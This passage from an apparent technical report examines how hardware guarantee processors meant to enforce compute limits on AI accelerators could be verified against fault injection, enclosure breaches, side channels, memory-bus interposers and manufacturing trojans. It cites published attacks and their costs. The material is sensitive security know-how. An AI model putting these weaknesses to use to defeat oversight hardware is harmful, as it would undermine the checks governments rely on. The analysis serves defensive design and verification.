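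A cheap general-purpose chip is not a fair stand-in for a purpose-built guarantee processor. But the attackers were individuals and small teams, and a state could spend far more. Chips sold for security have also failed. In *DeepCover DS28C36*, Abdellatif and Hériveaux describe using two laser faults to exploit a hardware weakness in a chip for storing secrets. The makers of a cryptocurrency wallet had added that chip to make their product more secure.

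### Including faults in the proof

Engineers can extend a proof to cover faults. They first state a fault model, which lists the faults an attacker can cause, such as any one skipped instruction or any one flipped bit. They then prove that every listed fault is either harmless or detected.

The five-line program is short enough to check by hand. Suppose the firmware has no valid signature and the attacker can make the processor skip any one line.

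| Skipped line | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | The firmware starts if *ok* still holds "true" from earlier |
| 2 | The firmware starts if the chip still holds the hash of the genuine firmware that the signature belongs to |
| 3 | The processor stops, because *ok* is still false |
| 4 | The firmware starts |
| 5 | Nothing starts |

Three of the five skips are dangerous. An engineer who thought only about the branch might have repeated line 4 and left the other two skips unprotected. Petrie and Aarne mention repeating important steps as a common defence. Here the program needs to repeat all of lines 1 to 4, using separate copies of *ok* and the hash, so that if one skip defeats the first check, the second still stops the processor.

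The longer program has nine lines, and skipping any single line can't start unsigned firmware. But an attacker who can skip two lines has 36 pairs to choose from, and nine of them could work because each spoils both checks. The proof for one skip is correct but does not cover any of those pairs.

### Checking the gates

For hardware, engineers can automate this search. Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues (2022), in *SYNFI*, present a tool that works on a netlist, the list of gates and connections that software generates from the RTL. The tool makes two copies of part of a circuit and gives them the same inputs. In one copy it replaces a gate's function, for example by reversing its output or fixing it at zero. If *O* is the normal copy's output, *O′* is the faulty copy's output and *A′* is the faulty copy's alarm, a solver then looks for inputs that give

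*O′* ≠ *O* and *A′* = 0.

Any solution is a fault that changes the result without setting off the alarm. If there is no solution, that fault cannot succeed from the states the engineers specified.

Nasahl and colleagues applied the tool to the security chip OpenTitan. Its AES encryption circuit had no protection against faults at the time, and a single fault could weaken the cipher by changing the circuit's count of encryption rounds. They then protected the circuit's control logic by running three copies and comparing them. In the state they tested, none of 170,982 double faults could make the circuit release its output early, but about 7,000 of 35.2 million triple faults (about 0.02%) could.

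The triple-fault search took 38 hours on a 72-core server for a circuit only the size of about 356 simple gates. A circuit with 130,000 places for a fault has about 8.4 billion possible pairs and 366 trillion triples. At the same speed, checking the pairs would take about a year and the triples about 45,000 years.

Other methods avoid going through every combination. *SAT-based Formal Fault-Resistance Verification of Cryptographic Circuits* (2023) encodes the choice of faults in the logical formula, so the solver can rule out many combinations at once. The paper applies this to 19 circuits with 925 to 40,184 gates.

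### Redundant encodings

If a single wire carries "on" as 1 and "off" as 0, flipping that bit changes the signal to its opposite. OpenTitan's designers protect important signals by using more bits, for example 1001 for "on" and 0110 for "off". These codes differ in all four bits, so an attacker who flips one, two or three bits produces an invalid code, and the chip can raise an alarm.

A guarantee processor could use such a code for the signal that makes the interlock block data. Otherwise, a fault on one wire might release the data even if the processor had correctly decided to block it.

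OpenTitan uses a stronger version to protect its debug mode, which the proof of CHERIoT-Ibex left out. Entering the main debugging state requires a secret 128-bit token, which the chip checks three times. Nasahl and colleagues found no single fault that could bypass any of these checks. An attacker would have to flip seven bits at once to skip all three.

However, design software can remove the protection. When Nasahl and colleagues tested a four-bit signal that makes the chip erase its memory, two faults were enough to defeat it. The first and last bits of the code always matched, as did the middle two, so the software had merged each pair to save space. The circuit behaved the same as long as no fault occurred, so an ordinary proof that the netlist matched the RTL would have accepted the change. The engineers had to tell the software to leave those parts of the circuit unchanged, and then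 check the netlist again.

Even a correct code may not protect against faults if a single gate controls several of its bits. OpenTitan counts attempts to change the chip's operating state and allows only 24. The codes for 23 and 24 differ in three bits, but one gate controlled all three, so a single fault could keep the counter at 23. The attacker would gain only one more attempt, which Nasahl and colleagues consider impractical to exploit.

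The same problem would matter more for a FLOP counter. One of OpenTitan's protected counters keeps two numbers, *c*, which counts up from zero, and *r*, which counts down from a maximum, *N*. The circuit raises an alarm unless

*c* + *r* = *N*.

A fault that changes only one of the numbers breaks the equation. But the same "increase" and "clear" signals control both numbers. A fault on the "clear" signal sets *c* to zero and *r* to *N*, so the equation still holds and the alarm does not go off. OpenTitan documents this limitation, and designers can address it by protecting the signals separately. If a team used the counter for a FLOP cap without this protection, one fault could reset the count to zero.

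### Lockstep cores

Designers can protect a whole processor by running two copies of it in lockstep. Both execute the same program, and a circuit raises an alarm if their outputs differ. On OpenTitan, the second Ibex core runs a few clock cycles behind the first, so a brief disturbance of both cores would hit them at different points in the program. According to *SCRAMBLE-CFI* (2023), lockstep more than doubles the area of the processor. The added area would still be small compared with an accelerator.

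A fault in a processor is harder to analyse than one in a cipher, because a wrong value can sit unnoticed in a register until a later instruction uses it. A search that covers only a fixed number of cycles might end before that happens. Whether the wrong value ever has an effect also depends on the software. *μArchiFI* (Tollec, 2023) combined the hardware, the program and the faults in one model, but such models soon become too large, and the approach could handle only about 100 instructions with one fault.

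*Fault-Resistant Partitioning of Secure CPUs for System Co-Verification against Faults* (Tollec, Hadžić and colleagues, 2024) splits the analysis into two steps. The first step analyses the processor without any particular program. It sorts the registers into groups and proves by induction that a fault either stays confined or sets off the alarm, however long the processor runs. The second step examines specific programs, but only for the faults that the first did not rule out. This made it possible to analyse thousands of instructions on a processor the size of about 130,000 simple gates.

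The property they prove is called *k*-fault security. If an attacker causes at most *k* faults during a run and no alarm sounds up to cycle *n* + *d*, then every output up to cycle *n* is correct. The delay, *d*, allows for the time the chip takes to notice a mismatch. In a guarantee processor, the interlock would need to hold data for at least *d* cycles after the decision to release it, or the data might leave before the alarm sounded.

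For a development version of OpenTitan's Ibex, Tollec and colleagues proved that the lockstep mechanism detects any single flipped bit in either core or in the comparison circuit. They also found a flaw in the register file, the small memory that holds the values a processor is working on. Its error-detecting code missed some single-bit flips, which an attacker could use to get past a PIN check or work out the secret key of an AES program. The first step of OpenTitan's secure start-up was safe because further checks in its software caught the error. They designed a repair, proved that it detects every single-bit flip, and contributed it to the project.

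The result shows that attempting this kind of proof can reveal flaws that skilled engineers miss, even in a register file they built to withstand exactly this fault.

But the theorem covers only one flip, and two may be enough to evade detection. Nasahl and colleagues assumed that an attacker had already corrupted the address of the next instruction in one Ibex core, and looked for a second fault that would suppress the alarm. About 6% of the 111 faults they tried did so. Lockstep also doesn't help if both cores receive the same wrong data. If a fault corrupted a security setting on its way to the processor, as in the first attack on the RP2350, both cores would take the same wrong action.

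Proofs against two or three faults are possible for smaller circuits. Tollec and colleagues proved an AES circuit secure against two faults in under four hours, compared with 130 hours for an earlier tool, FIVER, and then analysed three. *Analyzing robustness of secure systems against fault injection attacks in processor microarchitecture*, by Tollec, Jan and Couroussé, describes follow-up projects on several faults and more complex processors.

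### Physical faults and fault models

Attackers cause faults by physically disturbing the chip, but SYNFI and similar tools model only the logical effect, as a change in what a gate computes. They ignore disturbances that begin and end within a clock cycle, the time signals take to travel between gates, and the chip's layout. Two gates that are far apart in the netlist may be close together on the silicon, where one pulse could disturb both. The proof would count that single physical fault as two.

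Engineers therefore still have to test the finished chip. The non-profit lowRISC, which manages the OpenTitan project, assumes that attackers have physical access. Its paper *OpenTitan's Pre-Silicon Security Simulation and Verification* describes both kinds of formal analysis as part of the design process, but says that work before manufacture is not enough by itself. lowRISC's partners also attack the manufactured chips, and its engineers can repeat the same experiments in simulation to learn why a fault succeeded.

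### Repeated attempts

The owner of a guarantee processor can also keep repeating the attack. Suppose a double fault succeeds once for every 999 times it sets off the alarm. If an alarm only restarts the device and the owner can make one attempt per second, a success will take about 17 minutes on average.

If the first alarm permanently disabled the device, the owner would have a 0.1% chance of defeating each one. An owner who attacked 16,000 devices could expect to defeat about 16 and lose the rest. That would not free a whole cluster from a compute limit, but it might be enough to steal a key or a model.

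A strict response would also harm honest owners, since natural radiation and unstable power can cause faults. If the device tolerated nine alarms and disabled itself at the tenth, the attacker could expect about 160 successes. The device would have to record each alarm in memory that survived a restart, and protect that record against faults as well.

At most, current methods could show that a complete guarantee processor will either follow its specification or raise an alarm within a known number of cycles, provided that the manufactured chip matches the netlist, the firmware is correct, and the owner causes at most one fault of the modelled kind between restarts. Nobody has yet proved this for a guarantee processor. The closest work, on OpenTitan, covers the processor core and the first step of start-up, but not an interlock, a FLOP counter or an update check.

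Such a proof would still be worth having. Three of the four fault attacks on the RP2350 needed only one fault, and a proof covering the right fault model for the whole start-up process would have exposed the weaknesses behind them before manufacture. The owner would then need to cause two or more well-timed faults, or a physical effect outside the model, without setting off too many alarms.

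## Secure enclosures and the theft of keys

An owner who wants to inject faults or read a signing key has to get equipment close to the chip. The enclosure is supposed to prevent this, or at least reveal it afterwards. Proofs about the processor depend on this protection, but no proof can show that a physical barrier has no weak spot. The enclosure's designers therefore have to rely on sensors, testing and specialists who try to break in.

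### Checking past conduct and binding future conduct

A tamper-evident enclosure lets an inspector see that someone has opened it. Petrie and Aarne think this is enough for checking past conduct, because a covert adversary wants to avoid detection. They suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear materials. Attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but an owner would probably struggle to defeat them across much of a data centre without anyone noticing.

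Seals would not stop a state that openly abandoned a treaty, since it could break them and use the chips. An agreement about future conduct therefore needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, which detects a breach and reacts before the intruder can disable the guarantee logic. One type has a fine conductor in its walls and measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance, which changes if the conductor is damaged. Another sends radio waves around the interior and checks how they reflect. Further sensors can detect lasers, radiation and abnormal voltages or temperatures. A battery keeps the enclosure working if the owner cuts the power. O’Gara and colleagues suggest supplying power even during shipping, because the sensors would otherwise be useless until the chip was installed.

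The milder response to a breach is to erase the device's keys. The owner then has no signing key with which to make false claims, but may still have a working accelerator that no longer obeys any rules. To bind future conduct, the enclosure also has to disable the accelerator permanently. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

- **Capacitors** could send a destructive voltage through critical parts of the chip. Designers could add them without changing the accelerator's die.
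- **Antifuses** are tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently. Thousands or millions of them could be spread through the chip, but only if its designer included them from the start.
- **Nanothermite**, a reactive material on the chip's surface, could destroy it with heat. This approach is more experimental and could create safety hazards.

In the basic design of 2024, every detected breach destroyed the accelerator. By 2025, Petrie and colleagues had made destruction optional.

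Engineers could prove part of a tamper response correct. When someone breaches the enclosure, a sensor must send a signal, and the signal must make the circuit erase the key. Digital logic handles the erasure, so a proof could show that it always finishes within a fixed number of clock cycles and that no firmware can prevent it. Detecting the breach depends on how the sensors react to every tool an attacker might use, which engineers can only test.

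### Keys that depend on the enclosure

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, measures small manufacturing variations that nobody can reproduce and converts them into a key. Many chips measure their own memory cells, but this does not protect the rest of the device from tampering. If the PUF instead measures the enclosure's walls, damage to the walls changes the measurements and the device can no longer derive its key. The key does not exist while the power is off, so this protection needs no battery.

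Deriving a key from a PUF may take seconds, which is too slow for attacks that call for a response within milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues describe a design that addresses this by using the PUF's circuits as active sensors after they have derived the key. The key must also pass through wires and registers, where an attacker might read it unless reaching them would first damage the PUF.

Losing the key also doesn't disable the accelerator unless the accelerator needs something encrypted with that key, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker would need to obtain that firmware only once to unlock every device, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

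| Enclosure | Result of a breach | Suitable use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | Visible damage | Checking past conduct | Someone has to inspect it |
| PUF | The device cannot derive its key | Checking past conduct | Slow to react without active sensors |
| Responsive, with key erasure | The device loses its keys and stored secrets | Checking past conduct and protecting models from theft | The accelerator may still work |
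| Responsive, with disablement | The accelerator stops working permanently | Binding future conduct | A false alarm destroys a valuable chip |

### Heat, repairs and false alarms

Manufacturers have sold secure enclosures for decades, mostly to protect small cryptographic processors. An AI accelerator produces far more heat, up to 1,200 W for Nvidia's B200. The enclosure could fit between the chip and its cooler, but it would then have to be thin and conduct heat well. If *P* is the power, *L* the wall's thickness, *k* its thermal conductivity and *A* the chip's area, the temperature difference across the wall is

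Δ*T* = *PL*/(*kA*).

In their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues considered a 700 W chip with an area of 820 mm² behind a copper wall 2 cm thick. The temperature difference across the wall is about 42 °C, so with the outside at 20 °C the chip would reach 62 °C. At 1,200 W the difference would be 73 °C and the chip would reach 93 °C. The B200 would stay cooler than this because it spreads its heat over two dies, but a thinner wall would still be desirable.

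Alternatively, the enclosure could surround the cooler as well. Air could flow through metallised foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, or liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside and pass its heat to a second loop at the boundary.

A larger enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to design but harder to maintain. If each accelerator has a 5% chance of failing within a year, the chance that all 72 in a sealed rack survive is 0.95⁷², or about 2.5%, and on average 3.6 would fail. Opening the rack for repairs would give the owner a chance to tamper with it. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators instead. This would be simpler in Nvidia's NVL72, where all the GPUs connect through central switches, than in the grid that links Google's chips, where one failure disrupts the routing of data.

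False alarms would be a bigger problem in large clusters. If each of 16,000 chips had one false alarm every ten years, the cluster would have more than four a day. Over the 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 training run, there would be about 237, roughly half the number of interruptions Meta had. If every alarm destroyed a chip, the owner would lose a tenth of the cluster each year. Less sensitive sensors would raise fewer false alarms, but they would be more likely to miss a real attack.

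### Side channels

An attacker may be able to learn a key through a side channel, without breaching the enclosure. A side channel is an unintended source of information about a computation, such as the time it takes, the power it uses or its pattern of memory traffic.

A formal definition of security against side channels starts with what the attacker can observe. Let *T*(*s*, *p*) be everything the attacker sees when the device works with secret *s* and public input *p*. The device leaks nothing about *s* if

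*T*(*s*, *p*) = *T*(*s′*, *p*)

for every *p* and every pair of secrets *s* and *s′*. If *T* records what happens at the processor's outputs in each clock cycle, this is the property that Lau proved for a cipher on a small processor. Formal methods work well for timing because the RTL determines how many cycles each operation takes.

Power use is harder to model. A common defence, masking, splits each secret bit *s* into two parts, a random bit *r* and *s* ⊕ *r*. Each part is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of *s*, so an attacker who observes only one learns nothing about *s*. Engineers can prove that every wire in a circuit has this property. But a real power measurement may combine the effects of many wires, and the two parts together reveal *s*. Engineers could prove security against an attacker who observes two or three wires, but they would still need to measure the finished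 chip.

The enclosure can keep precise probes away, but the owner supplies the electricity and can measure how much the whole unit draws. The accelerator draws much more power than the guarantee processor and would probably obscure most of its signal, but designers would have to test this.

### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

Three attacks exploited memory traffic in confidential computing, which is supposed to protect a customer's data from the operator of a server. Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt the data they send to memory. To cover large memories efficiently, they use deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. An observer can therefore tell when a value repeats without breaking the cipher.

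All three attacks used an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM was the cheapest. KU Leuven, where some of its developers work, says the interposer cost less than €50 and gave access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers without leaving a trace. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that a second group used WireTap to extract Intel SGX's attestation key with second-hand equipment costing less than $1,000. The group told The Hacker News (2025) that WireTap mainly breaks confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity.

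Both attacks worked on an older generation of memory, DDR4. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended WireTap to the newer DDR5, again for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, and could then sign reports for programs running without protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check by presenting a report from a different computer. If a compute limit relied on this technology, an owner could use the same method to produce signed evidence of a training run that never happened.

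The attack succeeded against constant-time code, whose timing does not depend on the key. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys on an AMD processor from a constant-time version of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. A proof that the code ran in constant time would still have been valid, because *T* would have included the program's timing but not the encrypted contents of its memory. If *T* had also included those contents, the proof would have failed and revealed the leak. Programmers could then have mixed fresh random numbers into each secret before storing it.

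A hardware solution would be to change the encryption with every write. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers did this, but it supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, while the server version supports up to 1 TB.

Neither Intel nor AMD treated the attacks as flaws it needed to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says again that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protections, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that, for the same reason, the company plans no mitigations. Intel also indicated to Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the memory encryption of existing processors. In *TEE Anchor* (September 2026), Sakurai still considered it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

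Customers have instead begun to check who controls a machine. Intel now offers ownership endorsements, in which the owner signs a certificate containing a machine's unique identifier. Sakurai proposes a similar scheme that works with several manufacturers' processors. A customer compares the identifier in the certificate with the one in the attestation evidence, and a report relayed from another machine fails the comparison. This check adds about five milliseconds.

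This helps a customer who trusts the data centre's operator. *AMD SEV-SNP (2026)*, an introduction to AMD's system, explains that the security model assumes whoever hosts the running hardware will not physically attack it. A guarantee processor cannot rely on that assumption, because its host is the party under suspicion. Proof that a chip belongs to the owner's data centre would help a foreign government only if inspectors could also control access to the building.

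Owners may not need physical access. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) forged AMD attestation reports using only software. They redirected data passing between the processor's components, which caused its security coprocessor to start the system incorrectly. A proof about the coprocessor's firmware might not have prevented this if the proof assumed that data was routed correctly.

The 2025 attacks also weaken the case for using confidential computing on existing chips as a temporary measure, which Petrie and Aarne suggested while engineers developed more trustworthy hardware. They warned that it was probably not secure against sophisticated actors with physical access, but Chuang and colleagues showed that even hobbyists could break it. The full flexHEG design would be harder to attack in this way because the accelerator's memory would be inside the enclosure. The guarantee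 processor should also keep its signing key on its own chip, so that the key never crosses a memory bus.

### A key stolen from an intact enclosure

Banks used the IBM 4758 coprocessor to protect cryptographic keys. Its tamper-responsive hardware had the highest rating under an earlier version of the US government's security standard. But in 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted keys from it without opening the enclosure, using commands that IBM's banking software accepted.

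The software did not properly tie together the two halves of a long key. An attacker could find two short keys by searching, combine them into a long key, and tell the device to export its other keys encrypted under that long key. The tamper sensors could not detect this because the device was following its program.

Engineers could have exposed this flaw by trying to prove that no sequence of the interface's permitted commands lets a user learn a protected key. They would have needed to model the two halves separately and allow the attacker to break a short key. The usual Dolev–Yao model treats all encryption as unbreakable, so it could have missed the attack.

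A guarantee processor would need a similar theorem covering every command an owner can send. The theorem should show that no sequence of commands can release the signing key or make the device sign a claim that its records do not support.

### What the highest certification covers

The current version of that standard is FIPS 140-3, and level 4 is its highest rating. To earn it, a cryptographic device must detect attempts to penetrate its enclosure and respond by erasing its unprotected secrets. It must also remain secure at abnormal temperatures and voltages. Petrie and Aarne found four devices with the top rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public attack that had broken any of them.

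The rating does not show that a device could withstand a state's best laboratories, nor would it show that a guarantee processor counted FLOPs correctly. It also does not require a machine-checked proof of the firmware. O'Gara and colleagues suggest extending such standards to cover side channels and the demands of high-performance chips.

Certification also fits poorly with the designers' emphasis on openness. IBM and Private Machines publish little about their tamper defences, and Petrie and Aarne suspect this is because secrecy is common practice in hardware security. A rival government would have to trust the testing laboratory or negotiate access to the design.

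The designers became more pessimistic about enclosures between their two reports. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues thought it was "unclear" whether states could defeat the best ones. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne concluded that states "can likely compromise" them. Both reports describe the best enclosures as very difficult to circumvent, based on public evidence, and neither estimates what it would cost a state to defeat each additional device.

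## Whether the manufactured chip matches the verified design

The hardware proofs described so far mostly concern RTL, which is text that anyone can read and check, but the parties to an agreement will hold manufactured chips. Someone who changed the circuit between the RTL and the finished chip could defeat the guarantee without touching the firmware or the enclosure.

### From RTL to silicon

Synthesis software turns the RTL into a netlist of gates. Other software places the gates and routes the wires between them to produce the layout, a drawing of every layer of the chip. A mask maker then uses the layout to make masks, the stencils that a factory (or foundry) uses to print each layer onto silicon. Each step has its own checks.

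| Step | Available checks | Who must be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| RTL to gates | A solver compares the two circuits | The solver's developers, unless a separate program confirms its result |
| Gates to layout | Software extracts the circuit from the layout and compares it with the netlist | The toolmakers, and the foundry that describes its gates to them |
| Layout to masks | Signed files, access controls and logs of changes | Everyone who sends, stores or converts the files |
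| Masks to silicon | Observers in the factory and microscope images of sample chips | The foundry and its staff |
| Silicon to finished device | Independent testing and tamper-evident packaging | The packagers, testers and shippers |

Synthesis software can contain bugs, and *Compiler Bugs Detection in Logic Synthesis Tools via Linear Upper Confidence Bound* (2025) notes that engineers often mistake them for faults in the design. A design that passes simulation as RTL can also fail once it is turned into gates. In one benchmark in *CktFormalizer* (2026), 88.2% of the AI-written designs that passed RTL simulation also passed as gates after layout, and the rest failed.

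A solver can check this step for every input. Let *f*(*s*, *x*) be the outputs and next state of the RTL when it is in state *s* and receives input *x*, and let *g*(*s*, *x*) be the same for the netlist. The solver searches for values of *s* and *x* that give

*f*(*s*, *x*) ≠ *g*(*s*, *x*).

If there are none and both circuits start in the same state, they behave identically in every later cycle, by induction. Many solvers can also write out a proof of this result, which each government could check with its own software.

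*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a chain of such checks that extends to the layout. In five weeks, AI agents directed by one researcher produced a verified compiler, a small operating system and a RISC-V processor. Hickey submitted the processor to Tiny Tapeout, which manufactures many small designs together. The proof assistant Lean checked the link from the specification to some of the circuits, and solvers checked the links from there to the netlist. In the version submitted on 10 August 2026, 288 of the 902 flip-flops, which each store one bit, came from sources that Lean had checked. AI agents wrote the RTL for the other 614 directly.

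Hickey also located all 288 in the layout. This shows where those parts of the circuit came from, but not that the whole processor is correct. No proof is possible beyond the layout, so the parties have to rely on physical evidence.

### A trojan made of two cells

A hardware trojan is a hidden, malicious change to a circuit. Designers build chips from a foundry's library of standard cells, each of which does one simple job, and a trojan can be as small as one cell swapped for another. For example, an inverter outputs the opposite of its input, while a buffer outputs its input unchanged, so swapping one for the other inverts the signal.

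In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used cell swaps to attack Ibex, a small processor core that other researchers had checked against its instruction set. In a 28 nm manufacturing process, swapping two cells made the core treat every program as having the highest privilege. An older 65 nm process required three swaps. The wiring stayed the same, and the swapped cells were practically indistinguishable from the originals in the available electron-microscope images. Dorschel and colleagues completed both layouts but did not manufacture the chips.

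On a guarantee processor, this trojan could let any program on the core read the signing key or reset the FLOP count. But a tester could expose it by running a program that tried to read protected memory. A version that waited for a secret trigger could pass that test, but it would need many more cells.

The images came from a public collection of four chips that Puschner and colleagues released in 2023. Dorschel and colleagues compared cells by the positions of their vias, the vertical connections between layers, scoring each pair from 0 if no vias match to 1 if all do. Pairs with the same width but different functions averaged between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older processes, but 0.5 at 28 nm, where five pairs scored 1. Sharper images would not distinguish cells whose vias are in identical places. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in newer processes, such as those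 used for AI accelerators.

Designers can ensure that any swap would leave a visible difference by avoiding the nine cell types that make up those five pairs. In the 28 nm version of Ibex, this increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. Avoiding these cells would not stop a foundry from changing the doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor conducts. Special imaging can reveal some of these changes, but covering a whole chip would be expensive.

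### Inspecting a random sample

Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing scans of randomly chosen chips with the open design. A scan shows transistors and wires, so the parties would need a published layout as well as the RTL, and evidence that the two match. This could require the foundry to reveal details of its cells that it normally keeps confidential.

Suppose that altered chips make up a fraction *a* of a large batch, and that an inspection recognises an altered chip with probability *q*. The chance of finding at least one in *m* random inspections is

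1 − (1 − *aq*)*ᵐ*.

If 1% of the chips are altered and inspectors always recognise an altered chip, examining 300 chips gives them about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. If they recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, the chance falls to 78%. If they cannot detect the alteration, the chance is zero however many chips they examine.

An altered mask would affect every chip made with it, so inspecting one chip could be enough to reveal a visible change. Inspecting many chips helps mainly when the attacker has altered only some of them, perhaps by using a second set of masks for one batch.

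Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one finished device in 1,000. They calculate a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of catching a batch of 1,000 altered devices, though their footnote mislabels this formula as the chance that no altered device is sampled. To save money, they would image only some of the sampled devices. If inspectors imaged one in ten of the sampled devices, and only imaging could reveal the change, the chance of catching the batch would be less than 10%.

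A fixed inspection rate also gives little protection to a single cluster. At a rate of one in 1,000, inspectors would check 16 chips in a cluster of 16,000. If 1% of the chips had been altered, they would find an altered one only about 15% of the time. If only one chip had been altered, inspecting 300 would find it less than 2% of the time, and one chip might be enough to steal a model.

Aarne and Petrie propose giving each customer a random selection of devices, so that a state that had altered a batch of chips could not just buy that batch. A state that bought a fifth of all production would have to alter about 5,000 devices to receive 1,000 of them. If inspectors sampled one device in 1,000, altering 5,000 devices instead of 1,000 would raise the state's chance of being caught from 63% to more than 99%, again assuming that the inspectors recognised the change.

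Aarne and Petrie would also station representatives of each bloc in the factory and lock the equipment so that making any other design would require an international body's permission. They think an attacker would have to compromise several machines, the random assignment of chips to testing sites, and the final inspection. But Dorschel and colleagues point out that one person with access to the layout files could swap cells, and the factory would then follow its normal procedure. The lock would therefore have to compare the files with the approved design after the last point at which anyone could change them.

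Detailed inspection usually destroys the chip, so the parties cannot do it on the chips they will use. X-ray imaging can leave a chip intact, but at the necessary resolution it has so far required a particle accelerator. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) describes a cheaper method that uses a modified digital camera and infrared light, which passes through silicon. The method can photograph a chip already mounted on a circuit board, but shows only large and medium-sized features. Inspectors could use it to check every guarantee processor for large added circuits before sealing the enclosure, and use the electron microscope only on a sample.

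The IRIS paper relies on self-tests for the smallest features. But *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) warns that a malicious manufacturer could also alter any circuit that designers add to detect trojans.

### Running the logic on an FPGA

A foundry that makes an ordinary chip can see where each function is, but an FPGA's manufacturer does not know which part will hold the FLOP counter, because the chip gets its function later, when somebody loads a configuration. Petrie and Aarne add that the parties can audit the configuration publicly, and that the chip's regular structure may make irregularities easier to find.

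They also suggest giving devices different configurations that perform the same logic. If each device places a critical gate at random in one of 10,000 positions, a trojan that affects one fixed position would hit that gate in only one or two devices in a cluster of 16,000. This could defeat an attempt to evade a compute limit, but it might not prevent a theft.

One proof about the RTL could cover all the variants if a solver showed that each configuration is equivalent to the RTL. Part of this is already possible. *Generation of Compiler Backends from Formal Models of Hardware* (2024) presents Lakeroad, a tool that uses solvers to fit designs to the building blocks of four FPGA families. Lakeroad still relies on another program, Yosys, to write its output, and further software must turn that output into the configuration file.

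An FPGA also has fixed circuits, including those that load the configuration, and a trojan in those could load a different one. The owner might also try to replace the configuration, so the device would need to protect it as carefully as its firmware. FPGAs are slower and larger than fixed circuits that do the same work, so they would be a better fit for the small core that applies the rules than for an interlock that handles terabytes per second.

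### Processors from several makers

In their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues asked whether there was any good reason not to use three FPGAs and have them vote. If the device follows the majority, two uncorrupted processors will outvote a corrupted one that approves a false FLOP total.

But if two of the three makers answer to the same state, that state controls the majority. Its processors could approve a training run above the limit in its own data centres and block permitted work in a rival's. The three makers therefore need to answer to three independent governments. They also need separate supply chains, because an attacker inside a shared foundry could alter all three processors.

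As with signatures on updates, a stricter rule makes violations harder to approve but permitted work easier to block.

| Voting rule | Corrupted processors needed to approve a violation | Corrupted processors needed to block permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 2 | 2 |
| Three of three | 3 | 1 |
| Two of two, as in the design for two rival blocs | 2 | 1 |

The design for two blocs lets either side block a false approval, but it also lets one bad processor lock the device by disagreeing. With only two processors, a mismatch does not show which one is at fault, so the saboteur could blame the other bloc. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge the risk of sabotage by a single processor in a footnote. Majority voting among three processors reduces this risk, but if an honest one breaks down, the remaining two must agree, and a corrupted one can then block every approval.

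Voting also does not protect secrecy, because any processor that can read a model's weights might leak them through a hidden channel while voting correctly every time.

### A state that helped design the system

Inspectors can show only that a chip matches its layout. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the design was trustworthy when it left the designers. In Petrie and Aarne's hardest case, the state that the device will monitor helped design it, so even a perfectly manufactured chip could contain that state's backdoor.

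Proof is most useful here against backdoors in the logic. Suppose a hidden timer makes the processor stop counting FLOPs after a year. A 100 MHz core would run for about 3 × 10¹⁵ cycles before the timer triggered, far more than engineers could simulate. An attempt to prove that the count includes every reported operation would fail, because the property must hold at every cycle. But the rival state would have to make sure that the specification included this property.

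The specification should also protect the chip's owner. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might use the guarantee processor to sabotage a rival's accelerators by shutting them down or introducing subtle errors that slow the rival's research. They compare the subtle version to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Engineers could try to prove that the interlock either passes each block of data unchanged or outputs nothing. This would rule out subtle corruption by the interlock's logic, but ruling out a malicious shutdown would require a separate theorem about when the interlock may block data.

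A state could also influence choices that seem purely practical, such as which cell library to use. By arguing for a library with many indistinguishable cells, it could make later tampering harder to detect without putting anything suspicious in the design. Aarne and Petrie propose that experts from rival states justify each design choice to one another. Those justifications should also cover the choice of library, foundry and design tools.

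### Accelerators that never receive a guarantee processor

A state could avoid all these checks by obtaining accelerators before anyone fitted guarantee processors to them. Inspecting finished devices would not reveal these diversions, so the parties would have to count every accelerator from the factory onwards, including those the manufacturer reported as faulty. Aarne and Petrie propose sending failed flexHEG devices to a trusted facility for destruction, and the same rule could apply to rejected accelerators.

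Petrie and colleagues suggest cryptographic pairing, which would prevent an accelerator from operating without one particular guarantee processor. They leave the method open, but a simple version could work like this:

1. The factory permanently stores the guarantee processor's public key in the accelerator.
2. Whenever the accelerator starts, it sends the guarantee processor a new random number.
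3. The guarantee processor signs the number, and the accelerator runs only if the signature is valid.

The accelerator must also be unable to run before pairing, or a thief could steal it before then. Each key must belong to only one accelerator. Otherwise, one genuine guarantee processor could respond on behalf of thousands of diverted chips.

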